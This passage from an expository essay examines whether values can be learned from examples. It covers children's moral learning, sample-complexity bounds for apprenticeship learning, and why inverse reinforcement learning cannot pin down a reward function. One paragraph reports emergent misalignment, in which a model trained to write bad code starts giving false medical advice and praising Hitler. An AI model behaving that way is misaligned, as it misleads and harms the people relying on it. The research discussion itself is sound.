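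The unaided models' failure doesn't show that children couldn't learn morality from such talk. Each model averaged the numbers for all the words in a sentence, so it couldn't distinguish "Adam hit the puppet" from "the puppet hit Adam". No learner with that limitation could discover who had done wrong. The successes don't show much about moral judgement either, because a model can recognise that a tweet is about harm without being able to determine whether the harm was justified. May suggests a stronger test: if an AI system fails to learn moral rules under the conditions human children are in, that would count against the view that children learn them by statistical inference. For the test to be fair, the system would need much more than transcripts.

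### Whether the evidence is too thin

Some philosophers think children know more about morality than they could have learned. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument, known as "poverty of the stimulus", about language. The argument is that children acquire knowledge they could have learned only from a certain kind of evidence, but they never encountered that evidence, so some of the knowledge must be innate.

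The legal scholar John Mikhail defends the moral version in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008). He accuses his opponents of assuming that children need to learn only simple commands, such as not to hit other children. He thinks even young children's moral knowledge is more like a legal code, with abstract ideas about crime, contract and agency, and that neither instruction nor imitation can account for it.

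Mikhail's main examples are two trolley cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people say he may divert it. In the other, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, and most people say he may not. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail explains the difference by two rules that people know but cannot state. One prohibits intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Few parents are likely to have explained this principle to a young child. Mikhail says the initial evidence gives the idea of an innate moral faculty "at least modest support".

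Dwyer (2006) explains why moralities could differ even if part of morality is innate. On this account, children inherit general principles with open settings, and their surroundings fix each setting. Such a child would still need examples, but not very many. If there were, purely for illustration, 20 settings with two positions each, about a million different moralities would be possible. By the formula for finite lists in the first section, about 1,700 suitable examples would be enough to choose among them with 95% confidence and a 1% error rate. By the estimate above, an American toddler gets more corrections than that in a year just for harming others.

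Nichols replies that children have plenty of evidence, because they can use the size principle to learn both double effect and the difference between doing and allowing. May gives the example of a child who might make a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that he will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if adults nearly always object to intended harms, each objection adds support for the narrower rule against them. *Learning Moral Rules* suggests that children see such distinctions in daily life, such as when an adult scolds a boy more for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. A few different cases like this might be enough for him to generalise.

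This reply depends on how often adults object to intended harms and how often to side effects, which nobody in the dispute has reported. Dahl didn't sort the situations that way. Toddlers presumably get told off for plenty of accidents, particularly at mealtimes, and each such scolding would weaken the case for the narrower rule. The evidence on Mikhail's side is also incomplete, because most of the people who judge trolley cases are adults with decades of experience. Their judgements are weak evidence of what a child knows before encountering any evidence.

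In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that models and laboratory experiments can show only how children *could* learn morality, and that finding out how they do learn it requires observing their everyday lives. She also thinks her colleagues are too quick to treat whatever appears early as innate. For example, a well-known experiment seemed to show that babies of six to ten months prefer a shape that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years passed before anyone pointed out that the helpful shape had appeared together with a bouncing movement, which babies might simply like. Other laboratories have found the preference in only 37% of their experiments.

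Heyes's objection about norms is more specific. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit mental machinery for picking up whatever norms their society has. As evidence, they noted that norms exist everywhere, matter a great deal, appear early in childhood and motivate people for their own sake. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, points out that none of these facts is a poverty argument, which would have to show that a child's surroundings contain too little information for ordinary learning to work. Reading matters a great deal too, and nobody inherits machinery for it. She says that those who study norms, unlike some who study morality, haven't tried to make a poverty argument. She suspects the information is there, because adults "leak" their attitudes through their tone, their faces and casual remarks about other people, even when they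 don't mean to teach anything.

Dahl's observations support Heyes on at least one piece of moral knowledge. By about the age of three, children treat harming others as a different kind of wrong from making a mess. If the rates from the home visits hold from the first birthday to the third, a child will have experienced nearly 6,000 interventions over harm by then, which differ in force, wording and stated reason from some 85,000 others. That seems like enough to learn that the two kinds of wrong differ, but it doesn't show that children learn the difference this way, and it doesn't resolve the question of double effect. Heyes also notes that Nichols's own theory assumes children inherit rich concepts such as agent, intention and cause. Both camps therefore think children inherit a good deal, but they disagree about whether any of it is specifically moral.

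If children learn to distinguish harm from other transgressions because their parents do, then those whose parents distinguish them most sharply should learn to do so earliest. Dahl proposes testing this by comparing families, which would require many more than 26. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because shared genes could explain it instead of parents' reactions.

### Why the totals do not compare

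At the rate estimated above, a child receives about 90,000 corrections in two years. This is close to the 70,000 examples that the formula for finite lists requires for a rule 1,000 bits long, but only by coincidence. The formula assumes independent examples with correct labels, but a toddler may be corrected 50 times about the same couch, and her mother sometimes gives in and allows what she had forbidden.

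A child also affects which examples she gets. She can climb the couch again to see whether the rule against it still holds, or try it when her father is in charge. Her parents influence the examples too, because every cupboard they lock removes a situation in which they might have corrected her. In a ready-made dataset of preference comparisons, someone else has chosen all the examples before training starts.

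Each of those comparisons gives one yes-or-no answer, but a single correction can contain much more information. When a boy bites his sister, his mother may shout, pull him away and give a reason, while his sister screams. Dahl counted this as one situation, though mothers did as many as 27 separate things in a single situation. The sister's pain affects what the boy learns. In an experiment Dahl describes, preschoolers saw an adult forbid an unfamiliar action. They regarded the action as a moral wrong if it had hurt a puppet, but thought it broke a convention or no rule at all if it had only made a box produce a sound. A dataset that recorded only prohibitions would not distinguish the two cases.

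Emotional reactions can also change quickly. In a study that Heyes cites, adults playing a game saw another person grimace when they smiled, or smile when they grimaced. After only 16 of these exchanges, they became more likely than other people to respond to a smile with a grimace. Heyes thinks people do inherit some general dispositions that help, such as a tendency to attend to faces and voices and to find other people's approval rewarding. These dispositions make every correction more effective, but counts of corrections don't include them.

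A learner's existing values can matter more than the number of examples. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked adults to choose which of two groups of hostages to save. They showed each group as a die with the hostages drawn inside its spots. In the first experiment, both groups always had the same number of people. After each choice, the researchers told some participants whether it was correct under a hidden rule, which was to pick the die with more spots for some and the die with fewer for others. After 30 rounds these participants had learned the meaningless rule, and they kept applying it when the feedback stopped. But in a second experiment, when following the rule would have meant saving fewer people, participants preferred to save more.

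## How many demonstrations suffice to imitate an expert

A learner can learn by watching an expert as well as by being corrected. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the best-known estimate of how many demonstrations are enough. Abbeel and Ng wanted machines to learn tasks like highway driving. Both could drive, but they doubted they could write down a reward function for driving well, because it would need exact weights for goals such as keeping a safe distance and staying away from the kerb. Their method, apprenticeship learning, finds a policy that earns almost as much reward as the expert's, even if the weights stay unknown.

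### Matching the expert's totals

The programmer lists k *features*, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes the current situation. For a driver, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of these features. The weights can be positive or negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

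A feature's total is its sum over a whole trip, with each successive step discounted by another factor of γ. If γ = 0.99, a car that never leaves the right-hand lane has a right-lane total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Because the reward at each step is a weighted sum of the features, the total reward for a trip is the same weighted sum of the feature totals. Two drivers with the same average feature totals therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

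A near match is almost as good as an exact one. Suppose the expert's right-lane total averages 60, the learner's averages 60.05, and no other average total differs by more. Then their average rewards can't differ by more than 0.05, since the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap.

To find such a policy, the program averages the expert's totals over the demonstrations and starts with an arbitrary policy. It then searches for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is no more than the tolerance ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and searches again.

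At the end, it can mix the policies by picking one at random before each trip. If the expert splits every trip equally between two lanes, the mixture might have an equal chance of staying in either lane for the whole trip. The average time in each lane would then match the expert's, although no single trip would look like the expert's.

The learner also copies the expert's faults, so it will perform poorly if the expert does, as Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Their own method treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the feature weights. If the programmer knows which features are good and which are bad, the learner can outperform the expert, and it can even find a cautious policy without demonstrations.

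### From totals to a number of demonstrations

With only m demonstrations, the estimates of the expert's totals will be slightly wrong. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than ε if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where each demonstration is a whole trip. The factor 1 − γ is there because a total can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). The logarithm comes from adding up the chances that any of the k estimates is badly off.

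The k in front comes from measuring the match by the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, which must stay within ε. With 1,000 features, each gap must be about 32 times smaller than with one. Making an average 32 times more accurate takes about 1,000 times as much data.

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. With γ = 0.9, where rewards matter for roughly 10 steps ahead instead of 100, the bound falls to about 1.2 million for 10 features and 210 million for 1,000.

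### The argument that values must have few dimensions

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses these figures to argue that human values are learnable only if they have few dimensions. It concludes that "we are doomed" if complex values take at least 20 billion samples, but that values with only 10 dimensions would take about 1/200 as many. It suggests that evolution squeezed human motivation through a few simple channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. Inconsistent values might then be a good sign, because this compression loses information. The essay expresses confidence in the direction of the argument, but not in the numbers.

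The bound also doesn't support the direction of the essay's claim. It gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote, but the essay treats it as the number needed. Even if 21 billion demonstrations are provably enough, 20 could be enough too.

Most of the dependence on k is also an artifact of the proof. As the right-lane example showed, it is enough to keep each gap small separately, and the same demonstrations can be used to estimate all the totals. Syed and Schapire prove a bound in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. They believe the bound also applies to the earlier method, citing a personal communication from Abbeel.

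The essay also treats ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. But ε is an amount of total reward, which can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so the tolerance is 0.1% of the maximum. The table shows the effect of both points for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The last column assumes no other sources of error.

| Tolerated shortfall | Features | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the maximum | 10 | 120 million | 108 million |
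| 0.1% of the maximum | 1,000 | 21 billion | 191 million |
| 10% of the maximum | 10 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| 10% of the maximum | 1,000 | 2.1 million | 19,000 |

A shortfall of 10% of the maximum may still be too much. If the expert earns only 20 out of a possible 100, the learner could earn as little as 10, half as much.

k is a poor measure of the complexity of someone's values because it only counts the features on the programmer's list. Adding the car's colour increases k without changing what the driver wants. A single feature called "good driving" would reduce k to 1, but someone would still have to define good driving. If the list leaves out something the expert cares about, the guarantee weakens by an amount that more demonstrations can't reduce. For example, a cook whose list includes "tastes of nuts" but not "contains nuts" could match the expert's total for every feature on the list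 and still serve the peanut oil.

### How many demonstrations a learner needs

A lower bound on the number of demonstrations is a proof that no method can always succeed with fewer. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves one for a learner who sees the features of the expert's situations but not the expert's actions. The number of observed situations must grow at least in proportion to W²/((1 − γ)²ε²), where W is the maximum size of the weights. The paper also gives a method that needs only about that many. Neither result depends on the number of features, as long as the feature vectors have bounded length.

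Their proof uses a world with one good state and one bad state, in which the expert spends slightly more than half the time in the good one. Identifying the good state is like finding which way a coin is slightly biased, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² observations even if the learner knows exactly how the world works. For W = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to a million observed situations, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Any method therefore needs many observations to reach high precision, but adding features needn't greatly increase the number.

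Imitation takes fewer demonstrations when the learner can see the expert's actions. Moulin and colleagues note that if the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the number needed grows only as 1/ε, as in the formula for finite lists of rules. For experts whose behaviour varies, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound that grows with that variability and with 1/ε².

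A learner without features needs more demonstrations, because it doesn't know what to do in a state it has never seen. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst-case world with S states, the shortfall after N demonstrations of H steps each is at least on the order of SH²/N. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it visits. With 16,384 states and 100 steps, reducing the shortfall to 10 in that world would take on the order of 16 million demonstrations.

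Copying can also fail because small errors compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) considers actions that vary smoothly, like the angle of a steering wheel. If the system being controlled is unstable, the errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations don't help.

Recovering an expert's reward function is a different task from imitating the expert, and it has its own lower bounds. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound on the order of n log n samples for n states. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) study how many samples are needed to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. Their lower bound grows roughly with the square of the number of states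 when that number is large. Even a perfect estimate would be a set of rewards, not a single one.

### What the experiments used

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. Only a few regions carried a reward, and three moves in ten went wrong at random. For 64 features, γ = 0.99 and an error of ε = 0.1, which is 0.1% of the maximum, their bound comes to about a billion demonstrations. The learner approached the expert's performance after only a few, though by a looser standard than that error. Abbeel and Ng had also given it a model of how moves worked and a list of features that might matter. When they specified which regions carried rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

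A program that copied the expert in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. Learning about features takes fewer because the learner can apply what it sees in one square to a whole region.

In a second experiment, one author drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. From 1,200 samples per style and 15 features, the learner appeared to imitate every style, though there was no true reward to score it against.

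The weights the learner found generally made sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee them. In one style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learner crashed about as often as the demonstrator, but the weights behind its policy gave collisions a tiny positive value. The learner had copied the driving well, but its weights were poor evidence of what the driver thought about crashes.

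Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the earlier theoretical bounds "too loose to be useful in practice". Their method instead estimates which weights are likely, given the demonstrations and an assumption about how reliably the expert chooses good actions. On small grids with eight features, it used one demonstration to produce a limit on the shortfall that Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee. The limit held in 98% of 200 random worlds. This guarantee is weaker, however, and the limit was often too low when the method overestimated a careless demonstrator's reliability. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports limits of a similar kind that were close to zero after five or six demonstrations on a five-by-five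 grid.

Brown and Niekum also found that comparing totals can mislead when the match is poor. They used one demonstration of safe driving to rank several policies. A worst-case comparison of totals ranked a policy that tried to hit cars above one that avoided them but preferred the right-hand lane. Collisions take up much less time than lane-keeping, so the difference in lanes outweighed them. They got the correct ranking when they considered which weights were likely.

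### Whether a few components explain preferences

Human preferences may still vary along only a few dimensions, even though the bound gives no reason to think so. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, studied 550,000 preference comparisons, some made by people and some by GPT models. A language model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's and looked for the *principal components*, the directions in which these differences varied most.

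The first component alone identified the better answer 73.5% of the time on a standard test, compared with 73.3% for a scoring rule trained on the same comparisons. With a larger model, the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%. Predicting more specific tastes required other components. On humour, the smaller model's trained rule scored 69%, while one of the later components scored 96%. The component's score is somewhat inflated, because it was chosen as the best of 100 on the same test questions.

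These results came from models that had already been trained to score answers as people would, and that training may have combined many preferences into one direction. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also cites a study in which four components reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training, though they accounted for only about 15% of the total variance.

One commenter on the essay pointed to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Often one or a few directions inside the model control this change. Replying to the "elephant" objection from the first section, the commenter agreed that such a direction only measures goodness, and that the model's conception of goodness presumably lies in the many connections the direction activates.

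The commenter added that this conception can't be larger than the model itself, which is about eight gigabytes for some models. That is a generous upper limit, but by the formula for finite lists, a learner starting from nothing could need over four trillion examples to learn an eight-gigabyte rule with a 1% error rate.

The evolutionary argument faces a similar objection. In one version, described in a question posted under *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the genome is small, so the unlearned sources of human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of crude face detectors. But a commenter on the bottleneck essay replies that simple reward signals can produce complicated values, because what a brain learns also depends on its experience. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) likewise describes values as mainly linguistic concepts that people learn and that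 become linked to basic reward signals.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* reports that AI agents can learn human judgements about morality, honesty and fairness more safely when they represent the world as people do.

To test its claim, the bottleneck essay proposes checking whether predictions of people's preferences improve much more slowly after about 150 comparisons, as they should if values have about 10 dimensions. But a pretrained model's predictions might level off that early because the model already has the relevant concepts, so the result wouldn't show how much information those concepts contain.

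## Why unlimited demonstrations leave the reward function open

An apprentice can copy an expert without learning what the expert wants. To act for the expert in a new situation, though, the apprentice needs to know the expert's reward function. More demonstrations may not be enough to identify it, because even a complete and exact record of what a person does in every situation fits many reward functions.

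### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in 2000, in the paper that first formalized inverse reinforcement learning. They made the observer's task as easy as they could by assuming that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer knows its policy, its discount factor and the effects of every action.

A policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by departing from it for one step and then going back to it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's version of this condition as a set of inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action a:

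(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state, P_π is the same table for the actions the agent actually takes, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from each state. The whole left-hand side is therefore what the agent would lose by taking action a once.

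Every reward function that satisfies all the inequalities explains the behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because both sides are then zero. If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, anything it does is optimal. If R satisfies the inequalities, so does R doubled, or R with 5 added for every state.

Amin and Singh regard doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it as harmless, because this changes only the units and the zero point. Other differences between reward functions that fit the same behavior do matter. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze, so telling them apart requires moving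 the walls and watching what it does then.

### Moving rewards around

There is a general recipe for constructing alternatives that fit. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. This is *potential shaping*. On a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

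The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later pairs cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every journey from s₀ gains or loses this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Suppose the cook's employer walks to a café every morning. He can take the main road, or take a lane to the bakery, buy bread and go on from there. Each leg is one step, his discount factor is 0.9, and nothing after he reaches the café counts.

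Under reward function A, taking the main road is worth 8, walking down the lane is worth 0, and going on to the café with fresh bread is worth 10. The bakery route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he takes it. Now let Φ be 20 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else. This adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the walk down the lane and subtracts 20 from the walk from the bakery to the café. Under the resulting reward function B, he loves the lane (18) and hates carrying bread to the café (−10), but the bakery route is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9.

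The cook could watch him for a century without learning whether A or B is right. Then the bakery closes, and the council extends the lane straight to the café. If the 18 was for walking down the lane, he should still take the lane under B but switch to the main road under A.

| | Lane, under A | Lane, under B | Main road, under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Lane leads straight to the café | 0 | 18 | 8 |
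| Original situation, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

The second row depends on attaching the 18 to the action of walking down the lane. If it were attached to the move from home to the bakery, it would disappear once the bakery was gone. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that shaping attached to the move preserves the best policies however the environment responds to actions. But as long as the lane always led to the bakery, the cook could not tell whether he enjoyed the walk or the arrival.

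The third row needs no such assumption. The additions cancel only for the discount factor used to calculate them, so A and B are no longer equivalent as soon as the man becomes less patient.

### Watching the same person in other circumstances

The table also suggests that watching him in more than one situation would help. Cao and colleagues worked out how much it helps when the person makes mistakes in a known way. They assume the odds of choosing one action over another rise exponentially with the difference in their values. The person's choices then show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best.

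In a single environment, even unlimited demonstrations leave exactly one number per state undetermined. With 1,000 states and five actions in each, a reward function consists of 5,000 numbers. The probabilities of the five actions must add up to 1, so they provide only four independent facts per state, or 4,000 in all. More observations allow more precise estimates of those probabilities, but 1,000 numbers in the reward function remain undetermined.

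Suppose the old man's odds of taking the bakery route are e raised to the difference in value between that route and the other. At γ = 0.9 he takes the bakery route on 73% of mornings under both A and B. At γ = 0.5 he would take it on 5% of mornings under A and more than 99% under B. If the cook saw 73% and 5%, she could calculate that the walk from the bakery to the café is worth 10 and that the lane is worth 8 less than the main road. She still couldn't tell what either road is worth by itself, because he has to take one of them every morning.

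Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two different environments, determine the reward function up to an added constant if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The constant doesn't affect the person's choices as long as he keeps receiving it whatever he does. But if the two discount factors or environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

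The theorem assumes two agents with the same reward function and known discount factors. People can't change their patience on request, and a more patient neighbour probably also wants different things. Changing the environment is easier. A deadline can also work, since a person's choices often change as it approaches. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the value of each final state, and the person can reach enough states in enough different ways.

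Amin and Singh consider an agent that never makes mistakes and an experimenter who can design the environments, deciding where every action leads. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds of each gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent, she finds how good that state is on a scale from 0 to 1.

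For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments. In each one, the experimenter learns what the agent would do in all 1,000 states, so she collects up to 27,000 choices. She still can't determine the reward function's units or zero point, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and has behaved like this by chance.

Because few experimenters can decide where every action leads, Amin and Singh also tested learners that could only rearrange the walls of a maze with 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error averaged more than 5 even for the best method they tried. When the learner picked each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. Picking mazes at random left it at 0.97 or more.

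*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into a part specific to each task, such as getting a car into a parking space, and a part that is the same in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The learner knows the first part and has to discover the second. If the learner can set the first part, it can reward the person for staying in a given state and adjust that reward until he changes his mind about staying. It can do this for every state at once, so about seven tasks are enough to learn the second part to an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, however many states there are.

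The reward function is then known except for an added constant. The payments come in known units, which fixes the scale, and someone with no wishes of his own would follow the money. But the method assumes that payments and values add up like two sums of money. People who are offered cash to break a promise may refuse any amount, or take offence and change their minds about the arrangement.

Usually the learner doesn't get to choose the tasks. For that case, Amin and colleagues give a method that proposes a policy for each task and receives a demonstration whenever the policy falls short by more than ε. If the unknown part of the reward consists of d numbers between −1 and 1, the method makes at most

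2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it faces. With ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes for d = 10 and 121,000 for d = 100. They also prove that in the worst case every method must make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d · ln(1/ε).

This bound covers tasks the learner has never seen, unlike the bound on demonstrations in the previous section. It limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. If the same task comes up every day for ten years, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make a mistake, and it will know no more about the reward than it did on the second day. The remaining mistakes will come when the tasks change. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner has found the reward, to within ε, once no possible task could cause it to make a mistake, but the learner can't ensure this if others choose the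 tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person notices every policy that falls short.

### Where the ambiguity does harm

Some uses of a reward function don't require the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which uses are safe under the field's three most common models of choice. In the first, the agent always acts optimally. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, the agent makes mistakes, but worse mistakes are exponentially rarer. In the third, the agent also values keeping its options open. This model may fit a traveller who takes a slow direct train because he might miss a connection on the faster route.

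If the model of choice is correct and the learner uses the reward in the environment where it observed the behaviour, the ambiguity does no harm under the second and third models. Every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward function does. Mistakes make this possible, because someone who often picks the second-best option and almost never the third reveals how the two compare.

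An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less than one that sometimes does, because its behaviour shows which policies are best but, except in trivial cases, not how the others rank. That is enough for a machine that can find the best policy, but a machine that can't may pick a terrible one because it can't tell which of the others are reasonably good.

The guarantee no longer holds under any of the three models when the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery floor divided into squares. An agent that tries to step right moves one square right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way.

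Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, including diagonal steps. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for either rightward diagonal. Trying to go right on the wet floor is worth 1 on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If steps to the left have the opposite values and steps straight up or down are worth 0, the two functions give every action the same average reward. When the floor dries and every step goes where the agent intends, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

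Skalse and Abate prove that keeping a change in the environment small does not guarantee that the damage will be small. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small difference means little loss from using one in place of the other. After any change in how actions work, or in the discount factor (provided that actions affect what happens), two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can differ by 1, the maximum.

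This can happen on the walk to the café if Φ is 200 at the bakery instead of 20. The lane is then worth 180 and the walk from the bakery to the café −190, so at γ = 0.9 the route is still worth 9. At γ = 0.91 it is worth 180 − 172.9 = 7.1, and the main road is better. Under A, the same change in γ raises the value of the bakery route to 9.1. A large enough Φ will reverse the decision however small the change in γ.

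Few people get a reward of 180 from a lane and −190 from the road that follows it. A learner would be much safer here if its prior made such large, nearly cancelling rewards very unlikely. Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions of this sort and report that most of their analysis still holds under them. But their results for a learner that only has to be right with high probability are preliminary, and that guarantee would be enough for many purposes.

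### A slightly wrong model of choice

Everything so far assumes that the learner has the right model of how people choose. No model of human choice is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model can be before the learner draws false conclusions.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can misjudge how careful a person is and still rank every policy correctly. If it only needs the best policy, its model of the person can be almost entirely wrong, as long as the person takes every action now and then and takes the best ones most often. A learner that assumes people always act optimally cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

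None of the three models is robust to an error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions. Suppose the old man gets 180 from the lane and −190 from the walk after it, and his discount factor is 0.91, so he takes the main road. The cook assumes a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor and the same rewards, he would go to the bakery. She therefore rules out his true reward function on the first morning, and watching him on more mornings does not correct the mistake. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often pick a discount factor more or less arbitrarily.

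Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof uses reward functions very close to zero. Such functions describe people who hardly care what happens, and Skalse and Abate suggest these cases are unlikely.

For people, assuming the wrong kind of discounting may be a bigger problem than assuming the wrong discount factor. All three models use a constant discount factor, but psychologists have a lot of evidence that people discount *hyperbolically*, so the first day of delay matters much more than the thirtieth. For example, a reward might lose half its original value after one day and two thirds after two.

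Suppose a cake gives the old man 10 units of enjoyment and 16 units of indigestion the next day. In front of the bakery window, the cake is worth 10 − 16/2 = 2 to him, so he buys it. The evening before, it was worth 10/2 − 16/3, or about −0.3, so he had planned to take the main road. With a constant discount factor γ, the two values would be 10 − 16γ and γ(10 − 16γ), which always have the same sign. A learner who assumes constant discounting therefore can't explain both the plan and the purchase with one reward function. She has to conclude that he wanted the cake, that he didn't, or that what he wants changes overnight.

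Wrong assumptions about what a person could have done are dangerous too. If the old man comes home with turnips because the shop had nothing else, a cook who assumes the shop was fully stocked will conclude that the old man loves turnips. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that mistakes about which options were available can be catastrophic.

Experimental results are somewhat more hopeful than the worst-case theorems. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models of human error from psychology and confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrank as the model improved. Better psychological models can therefore help in practice, though nobody can say in general how good they have to be.

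### The man who wants the opposite

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot use the same behaviour to infer both the reward and how people choose. This is the paper cited in the first section for the claim that a preference for simple explanations is not enough.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and so accounts for all of a person's skills, habits and errors. The ordinary explanation of the old man's walk is that he likes bread with his coffee and is good at getting what he likes. Another is that he hates bread with his coffee and always does what is worst for him.

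The first explanation uses a reward function R, and the second uses its opposite, −R. Choosing the option with the lowest total of −R is the same as choosing the option with the highest total of R, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour on every walk he could take. New environments and new discount factors could separate the earlier alternatives but not these two. If the cook picks the wrong explanation and tries to help him, she will give him the opposite of what he wants.

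Another unhelpful explanation is that he wants nothing and his planner is just a list of his habits. Yet another is that his planner is perfect and he wants to do exactly what he does, so each action he takes is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. When he eats a soup containing peanut oil that he couldn't taste, this last explanation implies that he wanted to eat it despite his allergy.

A preference for simple explanations does little to rule these out, even though they sound contrived. Let the complexity of an explanation be the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. To turn the ordinary explanation into its opposite, a programmer adds one instruction that reverses the sign of the reward and another that makes the planner reverse it back. These instructions add a few bits to the program, however complicated the man is. The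 same two instructions can turn the opposite explanation into the ordinary one, so neither can be much simpler than the other.

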